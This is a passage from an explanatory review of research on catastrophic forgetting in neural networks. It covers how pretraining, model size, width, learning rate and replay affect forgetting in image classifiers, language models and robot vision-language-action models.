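| Five text datasets | 36.7 | 16.7 | 73.6 | 77.7 |
| Five image datasets | 51.5 | 38.3 | 85.2 | 95.5 |

Pretraining reduced forgetting in every sequence. Split YahooQA gives the cleanest comparison, because both versions of DistilBERT learned the tasks almost equally well. On the image tasks, the network with random weights lost more accuracy than the pretrained one, even though it had learned less and so had less to lose. On split CIFAR-50, it lost about 36 per cent of its initial accuracy, while the pretrained network lost 8 per cent.

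The benefit of pretraining depended heavily on how varied the tasks were. It removed about two thirds of the forgetting in the three sequences of similar tasks, just over half on the five text datasets, and only a quarter on the five image datasets, where the remaining loss of 38 points is still catastrophic forgetting. Someone who tested pretrained networks only on split CIFAR would miss this, because the split benchmarks lack variety between tasks. The pictures in the five image datasets are just as small and simple.

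They also make it hard to compare remedies for forgetting once the network is pretrained. On split CIFAR-50, replay with one stored example per class left the pretrained network's forgetting at 7.1 points, the same as with no remedy. On the five image datasets, the same replay cut forgetting from 38.3 to 24.2 points. Mehta and colleagues question whether benchmarks of similar tasks are suitable for studying forgetting in pretrained models.

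### Fifteen kinds of text

To make the test harder, Mehta and colleagues assembled 15 text classification tasks. The network had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, recognise emotions in tweets, decide whether two questions meant the same thing, and so on. They trained several pretrained language models on this sequence and on the five text datasets. These are the results for four of them, again without a remedy:

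| Model | Weights | Forgetting, five datasets | Forgetting, 15 tasks | Initial accuracy, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 16.7 | 18.8 | 64.4 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 13.6 | 19.2 | 70.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 9.5 | 21.0 | 75.1 |
| BERT-Large | 336 million | 10.2 | 23.4 | 75.7 |

RoBERTa-base is similar in size to BERT-base but was pretrained on more varied text. Mehta and colleagues conclude that larger models and more varied pretraining reduce forgetting on both benchmarks. Their results on the five datasets support this, but on the 15 tasks the largest model had the highest forgetting score and the smallest had the lowest.

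The stronger models also learned the 15 tasks better initially, so they had more accuracy to lose. All four models lost a similar share of their initial accuracy, between about 27 and 31 per cent. The scores also varied by several points with the order of the tasks. These results suggest that none of the models had a clear advantage at retaining 15 dissimilar tasks, although the stronger ones still ended with higher average accuracy than DistilBERT.

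### Why the starting weights might matter

In Mirzadeh and colleagues' approximation, forgetting depends on how far later training moves the weights and on the curvature of the old task's error surface. Mehta and colleagues argue that pretraining reduces this curvature, and they call gently curved solutions flat minima.

They saved each network's weights after each of the first three tasks. These three points define a plane, and they drew a contour map of the task 1 error across it. On the five image datasets, both networks' weights moved about equally far from their values after task 1. In the example they describe, this movement raised the task 1 error much more in the network that started from random weights. The pretrained network's error stayed level after the second task and rose slightly after the third.

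They also measured how sharply the error rises near the solution. Within a small box around the weights w, restricted to 100 random directions, a search looks for the point w′ with the highest error L:

sharpness = 100 × [ L(w′) − L(w) ] / [ 1 + L(w) ]

Pretraining reduced sharpness in all five sequences. On the five image datasets, sharpness fell by a factor of about 20, from 2.1 to 0.1, and pretraining removed a quarter of the forgetting. On Split YahooQA, sharpness, measured over a smaller box, fell by only 15 per cent, from 10.4 to 8.8, but pretraining removed two thirds of the forgetting. The drop in sharpness therefore does not closely match the reduction in forgetting. Flatness may still contribute, but something else must matter too, such as the direction in which the weights move.

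Another experiment gives better evidence that flatness itself reduces forgetting. Mehta and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 on images of house numbers with two training methods. Both networks reached about 92 per cent accuracy, but λ was roughly 340 in the flatter one and 1,400 in the sharper one. When they then trained both on split MNIST, the flatter network had a forgetting score of 4.3 points and the sharper one 7.6. A network that started from ordinary random weights scored 17.6.

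They also tried random weights, rescaled without real data so that the slope of the error changed little between training steps. This network forgot 9.8 points. It had learned nothing before the first task, so part of the protection seems to come from a favourable starting point rather than from knowledge. All four numbers are averages over 25 sequences, and the results varied widely between sequences.

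### Larger pretrained image models forget less

In 2022, Ramasesh and colleagues studied how scale affects forgetting in two families of image classifiers, vision transformers and ResNets. They pretrained most of the models on ImageNet21k, which has about 14 million images in roughly 26,000 categories. They fine-tuned each model on five classes of CIFAR-10 (task A), then on the other five (task B).

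Ramasesh and colleagues found each model's learning–forgetting frontier by repeating the training on task B with several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and recording the accuracy on both tasks along the way.

The frontier improved steadily with model size in both families. A vision transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 points on task A while learning task B, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. The ResNet18 trained from scratch in their 2020 study lost close to 40 points. Forgetting also stayed low over longer sequences of tasks. The largest transformer learned ten tasks from CIFAR-100 in turn and lost an average of 1.8 points per task, and 2.9 at most.

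These tests used a separate output layer for each task, but Ramasesh and colleagues also ran one with a shared layer. The model sorted pictures into broad categories, such as aquatic mammals or trees, while the examples changed from dolphins to whales and from maples to willows. Size and pretraining again prevented most of the forgetting. But the categories stayed the same, so the model did not have to tell new classes apart from old ones, the problem that caused the worst failures on split MNIST.

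Pretrained models also learn task A better, which might explain why they do better on the frontier. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by stopping the fine-tuning of pretrained ResNets early, so that their accuracy on task A matched that of the same networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot much less. The comparison was imperfect because the networks trained from scratch needed 15,000 training steps per task, many more than the pretrained ones. Comparing whole frontiers reduces this problem but may not remove it.

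Without pretraining, making the networks larger did not clearly help. The networks trained from scratch had almost the same frontier from ResNet26, with 14 million weights, to ResNet200, with 62.6 million. A researcher who tested the effect of size only with random starting weights, as is usual, would have missed that size matters for pretrained models.

More pretraining images and longer pretraining both improved the frontier, though one of the smaller transformers lost only about 3 points after pretraining on a sixteenth of ImageNet21k. ResNets pretrained on unlabelled images also resisted forgetting, and the larger ones resisted it better.

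### How much the classes overlap

Ramasesh and colleagues looked for an explanation in the features, the list of numbers that a network computes for each picture just before its output layer. Training on one picture changes the network's answers for another picture more if the two have similar features. If their features are at right angles, training on one hardly affects the other, at least in that layer.

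To measure the overlap between two classes A and B, they compared the features a of pictures in A with the features b of pictures in B:

overlap = Σ (a · b)² / √[ Σ (a · a′)² × Σ (b · b′)² ]

Each sum runs over all pairs of pictures. The overlap is 0 if the features of the two classes are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. After training on task A, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a ResNet101 trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained one. If each class had one picture, these values would correspond to angles of about 18 and 47 degrees. Like forgetting, the overlap shrank as pretrained models grew but showed no clear trend with size in networks trained from scratch.

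This fits their 2020 finding that a network forgets less when it has already learned to keep different kinds of things apart. The evidence is a correlation, and Ramasesh and colleagues call it only a partial explanation. This explanation is also compatible with the one based on flat minima. If training on a new class barely changes the answers for an old one, the old error surface is nearly flat in the directions in which that training moves the weights. This might explain why sharpness in random directions predicted the amount of forgetting so poorly.

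### Unfamiliar pictures and the pretraining itself

CIFAR pictures resemble many images in ImageNet21k, so these tests may have been too easy. Ramasesh and colleagues estimated how familiar a new dataset was by training only a new output layer on the frozen pretrained network. If this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning the whole network, the network already had suitable features. On photographs of pets, a ResNet101 reached 90 per cent accuracy with only a new output layer and 92 per cent with full fine-tuning. On house numbers, the figures were 38 and 90 per cent.

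Larger models also did better on the unfamiliar datasets, but their error sometimes fell more slowly with size. The average error on tasks A and B fell roughly as a power of model size. According to the fitted curves for vision transformers, making a model 15 times larger would cut this error to about 7 per cent of its former value on flowers, but only to about 43 per cent on house numbers.

Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification. A small test with language models also found that larger ones did better, although the trend took a different form. A more serious limitation is that all these scores measure the loss of tasks that the model learned during fine-tuning. Ramasesh and colleagues separately tested how well the models still performed on ImageNet21k, the task they had learned in pretraining. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

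| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 5.7 million weights | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Vision transformer, 86.7 million | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |
| ResNet26, 14.0 million | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet200, 62.6 million | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

The largest transformer, which had lost less than half a point on the first half of CIFAR-10, lost nearly 5 points on its pretraining task after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and about 17 after house numbers. The ResNets lost more than half of their accuracy on that task after CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it after house numbers. Larger models also had less of this vertical forgetting, but a model that remembered its fine-tuned tasks could still lose its earlier abilities.

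Some of this drop might occur because the old output layer no longer matches the changed features, even if the features still contain the information needed. In *Transfer without Forgetting*, Boschini, Bonicelli and colleagues (2022) tested the features without the old output layer. They pretrained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and then trained it on split CIFAR-100 with replay. At each stage, they classified pictures from the pretraining data by finding the pictures with the most similar features. Accuracy fell steadily as the network learned new tasks, so the features themselves had become less suitable for the old classes.

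Boschini and colleagues point out that this also harms later learning. The first new task benefits fully from pretraining, but every later task starts from weights that have drifted further from the pretrained ones. They kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and, while training on new tasks, held selected features close to the copy's. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 points over other methods when the network had to distinguish all the classes it had seen.

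Pretraining on more data does not always help a model withstand fine-tuning either. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured how robust classifiers were to unusual kinds of images before and after fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning dataset was small, models pretrained on the largest collections of web images could end up less robust than models pretrained on smaller, curated ones.

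### Robot models with three billion weights

The largest contrast between small and pretrained models comes from robotics. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Each has about three billion weights and was pretrained on images and text, then on demonstrations from many robots. The paper compared them with three small models of 15 to 26 million weights, trained from scratch except for the part that reads the instruction.

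All five models learned tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. It has four sets of ten tasks, such as putting different groceries in a basket or moving a bowl from different places to a plate. The models learned the tasks in each set in sequence from demonstrations. For replay, Liu and colleagues stored 1,000 moments from each task's demonstrations, about a fifth of the data, and drew half of each training batch from this store.

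The measure of forgetting was negative backward transfer, where 0.10 means that success rates fell by an average of ten percentage points after the model had learned the tasks. Averaged over the four sets, it was −0.016 for Pi0 and 0.027 for GR00T, compared with 0.127 to 0.245 for the small models. Pi0's negative score means that its success on old tasks rose slightly as it learned new ones.

The amount of replay made a large difference. These are the averages over three of the four sets, leaving out the most varied one:

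| Stored examples per task | Pi0 | GR00T | Small diffusion model | Small transformer | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The pretrained models forgot about as much as the small ones with ten replay examples per task, but far less with 100. Their advantage was therefore largely that they needed less replay. On the most varied set, GR00T still forgot substantially with 100 examples, with a negative backward transfer of 0.53.

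Liu and colleagues also trained the pretrained models without replay. On the set with groceries, negative backward transfer was 0.70 for Pi0 and 0.75 for GR00T, so both lost more than three quarters of the success they had when they first learned the tasks. With EWC, the value was still 0.61 for Pi0 and 0.77 for GR00T, and GR00T became worse at learning new tasks. On the most varied set, EWC reduced forgetting by only two or three points.

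This happened even though GR00T's vision and language parts stayed frozen and Pi0's language and action parts were fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Freezing most of a pretrained model is evidently not enough to protect skills that depend on the part still being trained.

### A low score from learning less

The comparison between the large and small robot models does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models also differ in size and architecture. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Pi0's architecture from random weights, with 1,000 replayed examples per task. Over three sets of tasks, the resulting model's negative backward transfer was −0.039, compared with −0.032 for the pretrained version, so pretraining had no benefit by this measure.

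However, the network trained from scratch had learned much less, with an average success rate of 66 per cent compared with 86 per cent for the pretrained version. A network that completely forgets a task loses 90 points if its success rate was 90 per cent, but only 40 if it was 40 per cent. A poorly learned task also has more room to improve through replay, which can cancel out losses on other tasks. On one set of tasks, the network trained from scratch had reached only 53 per cent success, and its success rate later rose by an average of 8 points.

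One correction is to divide each loss by the success rate the model first reached. On the most varied set with ten stored examples, GR00T lost an average of 0.77 from a starting rate of 0.85, and the small transformer lost 0.34 from 0.37, so both lost about nine tenths of their initial success. With 1,000 examples, GR00T lost about 7 per cent of its initial success and the small transformer about half.

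Size may explain part of the difference between the large and small models. Liu and colleagues trained several reduced versions of Pi0 from scratch. Negative backward transfer fell from 0.11 in the smallest (fewer than 20 million weights) to −0.05 in the largest (about 650 million). This seems to contradict the finding by Ramasesh and colleagues that size alone did not help. But the robot models used replay, unlike the image classifiers. Liu and colleagues also report no success rates for the reduced versions, so some of the low scores might again come from models learning less.

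### Lost skills that return quickly

A model that no longer performs a skill may still relearn it quickly. Liu and colleagues trained Pi0 on a new task with very little replay, then retrained it on the previous task. It regained its earlier peak in 6 to 11 per cent of the steps it had originally needed. The small transformer needed between 33 and 187 per cent, and on three of the four sets it took longer to relearn the task than to learn it the first time.

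They also swapped parts between versions of Pi0 from before and after training on a new task. Combining the newer vision and language part with the older action part hurt the old skill more than the reverse combination, which suggests that most of the damage was in how the model represented the scene and the instruction.

Pi0's fast relearning suggests that it had kept something useful, but does not show that the original skill had survived intact. The tasks in a set resemble each other, so learning the newer task might have made the older one easier to learn. For a robot's owner, losing a skill that returns after brief retraining is a much smaller problem than losing one that needs full training, provided that someone notices the loss and still has the data.

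### Real robots and changed surroundings

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, suspected that LIBERO makes forgetting look milder than it is. Its tasks are similar to each other, and some may have been in the models' pretraining data. Earlier studies also scaled the robot's movements with statistics from the whole task sequence, which gave the model information about tasks it had not yet reached.

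They tested pi0.5, a related pretrained model with 2.7 billion weights, on real robot arms that stacked bowls, hung up cups and folded towels. Without replay, its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 81 points in a sequence of one-arm tasks and 69 in a sequence of two-arm tasks. With replay, they rose by 1 to 2 points. The losses without replay are close to the 70 and 75 points in the LIBERO simulation, so the simulation may have been less misleading than Zhu and colleagues feared.

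A sequence that alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks was harder. The replay settings that had worked before led to severe losses on the two-armed tasks. Zhu and colleagues had to replay more often and favour those tasks, after which the average loss was 2.7 points. As with Mehta and colleagues' image datasets, a pretrained model needed more protection against forgetting when the tasks differed more.

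Replay can also fail to protect a skill outside the conditions in which it was recorded. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the Pi0 experiment with replay and again found almost no forgetting on the standard LIBERO tasks. They then tested the same tasks with changes such as different lighting, camera angles, object arrangements or instruction wording. With these changes, negative backward transfer was 0.40, 0.48, 0.42 and 0.16 on the four sets. Success under changed conditions often dropped to nearly zero after the model learned one or two more tasks.

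The replayed examples all came from the standard scenes, so the model may have learned to rely on details specific to those scenes. Ruiz and colleagues tested one model and trained it only once per sequence, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, the gap is large, and a forgetting score from the standard tests alone would not have shown it.

These models can avoid severe forgetting without replay. In *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026), pretrained robot models learned LIBERO tasks by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error instead of fixed demonstrations. Without replay, average performance on old tasks fell by 0.3 and 1.0 points on two sets of tasks and rose by 2.4 points on a third. The losses of 70 points or more therefore apply to supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and may be a poor guide to forgetting when the same models are trained in other ways.

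### Which part of the claim survives

A network usually forgets less of a task sequence if it starts from pretrained weights than if it is trained from scratch. Ramasesh and colleagues found this even when both versions had learned the first task equally well. But pretrained models can still forget a lot when they learn new tasks without protection. Mehta and colleagues' image network lost 38 points on varied tasks, and models with billions of weights lost most of their robot skills without replay.

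Small benchmarks would have been a poor guide to the amount of forgetting. On split CIFAR-10, the ResNet18 trained from scratch forgot roughly 80 times as much as the largest pretrained transformer. For the robot models, though, the same benchmarks would have correctly predicted that training on one task after another destroys old skills and that replay works better than EWC. Which case applies seems to depend on the similarity of the tasks and the training method, so knowing that a model is pretrained is not enough to predict how much it will forget.

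## Does forgetting shrink as models grow?

In 2022, Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger pretrained image classifiers forgot less, while size made little difference to networks trained from scratch. If size alone reduced forgetting, the heavy forgetting on small benchmarks would largely be due to their tiny networks, and developers could expect it to fade as their models grew. Other studies disagree about whether size reduces forgetting, both in small networks and in language models. Much of the disagreement arises because other things changed along with size.

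### Wider networks, briefly trained

A network can grow in width, with more units in each layer, or in depth, with more layers. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, varied both in networks trained from scratch. They used five rotated MNIST tasks, spaced 22.5 degrees apart, and split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks. Each network made five passes over each task's data, without any remedy for forgetting. These are the results for the narrowest and widest networks, in points or per cent:

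| Benchmark | Width | Forgetting score | Accuracy just after learning | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 32 units per layer | 36.9 | 95.5 | 65.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2,048 units per layer | 26.7 | 96.6 | 75.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Standard | 37.3 | 81.1 | 47.1 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Eight times standard | 29.4 | 87.5 | 59.7 |

The wider networks forgot less, even though they had learned the tasks better and so had more to lose. Extra depth did not help. On split CIFAR-100, a network with 10 layers and 3.7 million weights scored 29.4 for forgetting, while one with 28 layers and 3.6 million weights scored 36.2. The number of weights is not enough to predict forgetting, even on a single benchmark.

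The benefit of width disappeared when other researchers trained for longer. In 2020, Ramasesh and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on split CIFAR-10 for 30 passes per task, enough to classify every training picture correctly. Wider networks learned both tasks better, but the percentage drop on the first task hardly depended on width. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023), Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi compared short and long training on WideResNets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had also used. Wider networks forgot less after a few passes, but not when training on each task continued until it converged.

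Wenger and colleagues attribute the benefit under short training mainly to lower initial accuracy, which left less accuracy to lose. That doesn't fit the table above, where the wider networks had higher initial accuracy. On split CIFAR-100, the narrowest network lost roughly 46 per cent of its initial accuracy and the widest about 34 per cent. Longer training must therefore change something in addition to initial accuracy.

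### Lazy training and feature learning

In a very wide network, so many weights contribute to each answer that each one has to move only slightly to correct a mistake. The features that the inner layers compute therefore barely change during training, and the network fits the task mostly by recombining them. Researchers call this lazy training. In feature learning, the weights move far enough to change what the inner layers respond to, so units that first responded to random patterns may come to detect edges or wheels.

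Mathematically, training is lazy when a straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀ describes the network well throughout:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x) (θ − θ₀)

Here f(x; θ) is the network's output for input x with weights θ, and J(x) contains the slopes of that output with respect to each weight at θ₀. Feature learning changes these slopes, so the approximation becomes inaccurate.

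Lazy training protects old tasks because the features they rely on barely change, but it also limits what a network can learn. Wenger and colleagues found that the wider a simple two-layer network was, the less its weights moved relative to their starting size. In fully trained WideResNets, this relative movement remained large, even at widths beyond those in normal use.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, separated the effect of width from that of lazy training, in which a network's features change little. They did this by dividing the network's output by a factor γ. If γ stays at 1, training becomes lazier as the width N increases. If γ = γ₀√N, with the learning rate adjusted to match, the features change by a similar amount at every width. On split CIFAR-10, with forgetting measured as the share of initial accuracy lost, wider networks forgot less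 under the first scaling but not under the second.

The constant γ₀ controls how much a network learns features, from lazy training near 0 to full feature learning at 1. Forgetting stayed low until γ₀ reached about 0.1 and then rose steeply. Final average accuracy was best at about 0.1 regardless of width, because networks learned too little below that value and forgot too much above it. Above that value, extra width brought no improvement.

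This explains the conflicting results fairly well. The wide networks stayed close to the lazy regime after five passes over the data, but their features changed when they were trained to convergence. Graldi and colleagues repeated Wenger and colleagues' experiment and confirmed that longer training moved the networks further from that regime. Depth also tends to increase feature learning under the usual scaling, which may be why making networks deeper did not reduce forgetting.

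Pretraining may reduce forgetting by giving a network features that later tasks can use with little change. When Graldi and colleagues split Tiny ImageNet into five tasks of 40 classes each, the network learned features on the first task that worked well enough for the later tasks and barely changed during them. In that setting, increasing feature learning beyond a certain point reduced forgetting, and so did making the network wider. With only two classes per task, every new task changed the features. A first task with 40 classes is a very small substitute for pretraining on millions of images, but the result suggests why size helped the pretrained classifiers and not those trained from scratch. It also suggests that a large model will lose this protection when a new task needs features it doesn't have.

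### A scaling law for language models

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens, in 1,500 runs total. In some runs, they mixed a small share of the pretraining text into the new text, a form of replay.

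They measured forgetting as the increase in the model's loss on pretraining text. The loss is the average −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so higher is worse. This measures vertical forgetting, unlike the forgetting scores on split MNIST. They compared the models at the point in each run when loss on unseen text of the new kind was lowest, before the model began to memorise the training examples.

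One formula described the results:

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / [ (1 + Bp) × N ]^α + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The other five symbols are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. α determines how quickly forgetting falls with model size, and β determines how quickly it grows with the amount of fine-tuning text. B determines how much the injected pretraining text helps, and the formula treats that text as if it made the model larger. E is a small increase that remains at any model size.

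For scientific papers, the fitted constants are A = 1,523, B = 544, E = 0.06, α = 0.74 and β = 0.30. If the smallest model trains on 30 million tokens without any injected text, the predicted increase is

1,523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 + 0.06 ≈ 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68

In natural logarithms, an increase of 0.68 means the model typically gives the correct next token about half its previous probability. With 1 per cent of pretraining text, 1 + Bp is 6.44, which in the formula is equivalent to making the model 6.44 times larger. The first term drops to 0.16 and the total to 0.22.

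The same calculation for three kinds of text gives these predicted increases in loss, all for 30 million fine-tuning tokens:

| New text | 41 million weights | 41 million, 1% injected | 1.27 billion weights | 1.27 billion, 1% injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

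Larger models forget much less when trained on mathematics problems, which look least like ordinary web text, but size makes much less difference when the training text is Wikipedia. Mixing 1 per cent pretraining text into the smallest model's mathematics training reduces forgetting more than making the model 31 times larger. In one run, that 1 per cent was only about 600,000 tokens, and it hardly affected how well the model learned the new text.

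The remaining 0.05 or 0.06 appears to come from the learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate toward the end of pretraining, which gives a final improvement in loss. Fine-tuning raised the rate again, and Bethune and colleagues think this cancelled part of that improvement. In the largest model, this constant makes up more than half of the predicted increase in loss on scientific papers, so using a still larger model would reduce forgetting only slightly.

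The damage can also be expressed as the share of pretraining progress lost, which was as high as 80 per cent for the smaller models. Loss falls quickly early in pretraining and then very slowly, so even a moderate increase can undo much of that progress. Larger models lost a smaller share, but that share represented more computing time because their pretraining had used so much more.

The formula also predicted results for larger models than those used to fit it. Its constants were fitted only to models with up to 334 million weights, fine-tuned on up to 3 million new tokens. It then predicted the pretraining loss of the two largest models after fine-tuning on more data, with an average error of 0.83 per cent. That is a percentage of the whole loss, most of which was there before fine-tuning, so the percentage error in the predicted forgetting was larger. Still, small language models were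 a useful guide to models up to four times their size, and split MNIST has not been shown to be as useful.

Part of the apparent effect of size may come from the learning rate. Bethune and colleagues set each model's fine-tuning rate at one thirtieth of its highest pretraining rate. They had pretrained the two largest models at less than a third of the rate used for the others, so they also fine-tuned them at less than a third of the others' rate. This is a normal way to train large models, but it means the exponent α does not measure the effect of size alone.

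### No clear trend up to 80 billion weights

Results from the largest models in this comparison give the least support to the idea that larger models forget less. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on legal and medical material. The models had 4 to 80 billion weights and had already been trained to follow instructions. The researchers then tested them on 28 benchmarks covering what a model can do, how it behaves by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions, and reported each result as a percentage change from the original model.

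They found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. Smaller models lost more accuracy in citing sources, and small and medium models lost the most in mathematics. There was no such pattern in code, multilingual tasks or most changes in style. Similarly, *RL's Razor* found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The model family and the training method often mattered more than size. After supervised fine-tuning on legal material, answers became about 39 per cent shorter in the Gemma models and 36 per cent shorter in Llama, but only 3 per cent shorter in Qwen. On multilingual tasks, Llama lost up to 29 per cent, while Gemma was largely unaffected. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, with average losses of about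 3 per cent compared with 13 per cent under matched conditions.

These differences between families make the size comparison hard to interpret. The small group has a Qwen model and a Gemma model, while the large group has a Qwen model and a Llama model. If Llama is more prone to forgetting than Gemma, this could hide a benefit of size. Unlike the smaller Qwen models, the largest is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. With only seven models and this many differences between them, an effect of size would have to be strong to be detectable.

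Thede and colleagues also count much more as forgetting than Bethune and colleagues do. A model that learns to write short legal answers may give shorter answers elsewhere without losing the ability to write long ones. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes may be welcome. There is no obvious reason why a larger model should be slower to adopt a new default length. But a narrow test can miss a real loss. After legal training, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4 per cent higher on a test of general knowledge, while its multilingual performance fell by 16.4 per cent.

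### How much room pretraining leaves

A language model can store only a limited amount of information, estimated at 2 to 4 bits per weight for current models. Marek, Cho and colleagues argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) that forgetting depends on how much of this capacity is still free after pretraining. A model of a given size can be nearly empty or nearly full, so studies that compare only the number of weights may well reach different conclusions.

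They tested this with a tiny language model of 6 million weights. First they pretrained copies to convergence on mixtures of English and Spanish in different proportions. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. Copies that were better at Spanish were worse at English, which shows the model was too small to learn both well.

They then compared two copies of the model before and after fine-tuning on Spanish. One had been pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, or about 120 million tokens, which is close to the usual recommendation for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute. The other had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, or about 100 billion. That ratio is extreme but not unrealistic, because developers train small models for much longer than recommended to get good models that are cheap to run, and some have been trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight.

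During fine-tuning, a penalty discouraged the model from changing its predictions on text like that seen in pretraining:

total loss = loss on Spanish + λ × KL(old model, new model)

The second term is a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, and λ sets its strength. The copy with 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The copy with 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two. Heavily pretrained models learned Spanish but forgot a lot of English when the penalty was weak, and when it was strong they kept their English but failed to reach the target loss on Spanish even after 100 passes over the data.

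A model with longer pretraining starts with better English, so it has more to forget. Marek and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes that had all reached the same pretraining loss. The larger ones still forgot less. They had reached that loss with fewer tokens per weight and presumably had more unused capacity.

Spare capacity might also explain the scaling law. Bethune and colleagues' models were all pretrained on roughly 100 tokens per weight, so by this measure they were about equally full. But the fine-tuning sets were the same size for every model, so the largest model had far more room for the new data. Thirty million tokens is 0.7 tokens per weight for the smallest model and 0.02 for the largest.

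The results of Thede and colleagues are harder to explain this way. If small released models are closest to full, they should have forgotten more on every test, but they did so only on some. 60,000 fine-tuning examples may be too few to strain the capacity of even a model with 4 billion weights. Many of the measured changes, such as shorter answers or more refusals, may also have little to do with storage. The capacity experiments cannot settle this, because they used models of up to 46 million weights and inferred capacity from model size and loss rather than measuring it. Nobody has shown that 17,000 tokens per weight fill a model of several billion weights to the same degree.

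### Learning rate and the model's own text

A model with spare capacity can still forget if its learning rates are poorly chosen. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights to the same loss on English, using different learning rates, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. Forgetting was lowest with a high learning rate in pretraining and a low one in fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues suggest that a high pretraining rate leads to flatter minima, the same explanation Mehta and colleagues gave for the benefit of pretraining itself.

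Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate slows training. At low rates, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed, and below a certain point, lowering it further no longer reduced forgetting. With replay, the models could train quickly at a high rate and still forget little.

Replay also reduced forgetting more than size did. In one experiment, models of various sizes trained first on educational web pages and then on mathematical text. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, but replay with a strong KL penalty removed most of the forgetting at every size. This agrees with the scaling law, in which adding a little pretraining text reduced a small model's forgetting more than making the model many times larger.

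Few developers who fine-tune someone else's model have its pretraining data to replay. On split MNIST, researchers got around a similar problem by training a network to generate imitations of the old digits. A language model can already generate text, so it can produce its own replay data. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, sampled text from it, and used that text in place of the real data. In a simple test, they trained a model with 2 million weights to add numbers, reverse digits, sort them, and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but it forgot nothing when it was also trained on examples it had generated itself.

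The researchers also tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned model with about a billion weights. Prompted with only the start-of-text marker, the model wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical article or a computer program. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding a KL penalty on the self-generated text prevented almost all of this loss.

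How the model trained on the replayed text also mattered. Text from another model's pretraining set worked equally well with the KL penalty, which only penalizes the model for changing its old predictions. When the model instead learned to predict that text directly, it forgot more than with no replay, perhaps because the text was more new material to learn. This could help explain why Thede and colleagues got mixed results when they added general instruction data to their legal material. Those examples came from public collections, and the models had to learn the answers in them rather than preserve their own.

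### When early data get in the way

Larger models might also be better at learning new things after earlier training. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measured how much the data a model sees first impair what it learns later. This effect is different from forgetting, but the two are easy to confuse because both can leave a model with poor results after sequential training.

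In the first experiments, small image networks memorised random labels and then learned to classify digits or clothes correctly. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than if they had trained on correct labels from the start, while sufficiently wide ones were hardly affected. Greater width therefore helped networks learn the new task, but networks of all sizes still tended to forget the random labels they had memorised.

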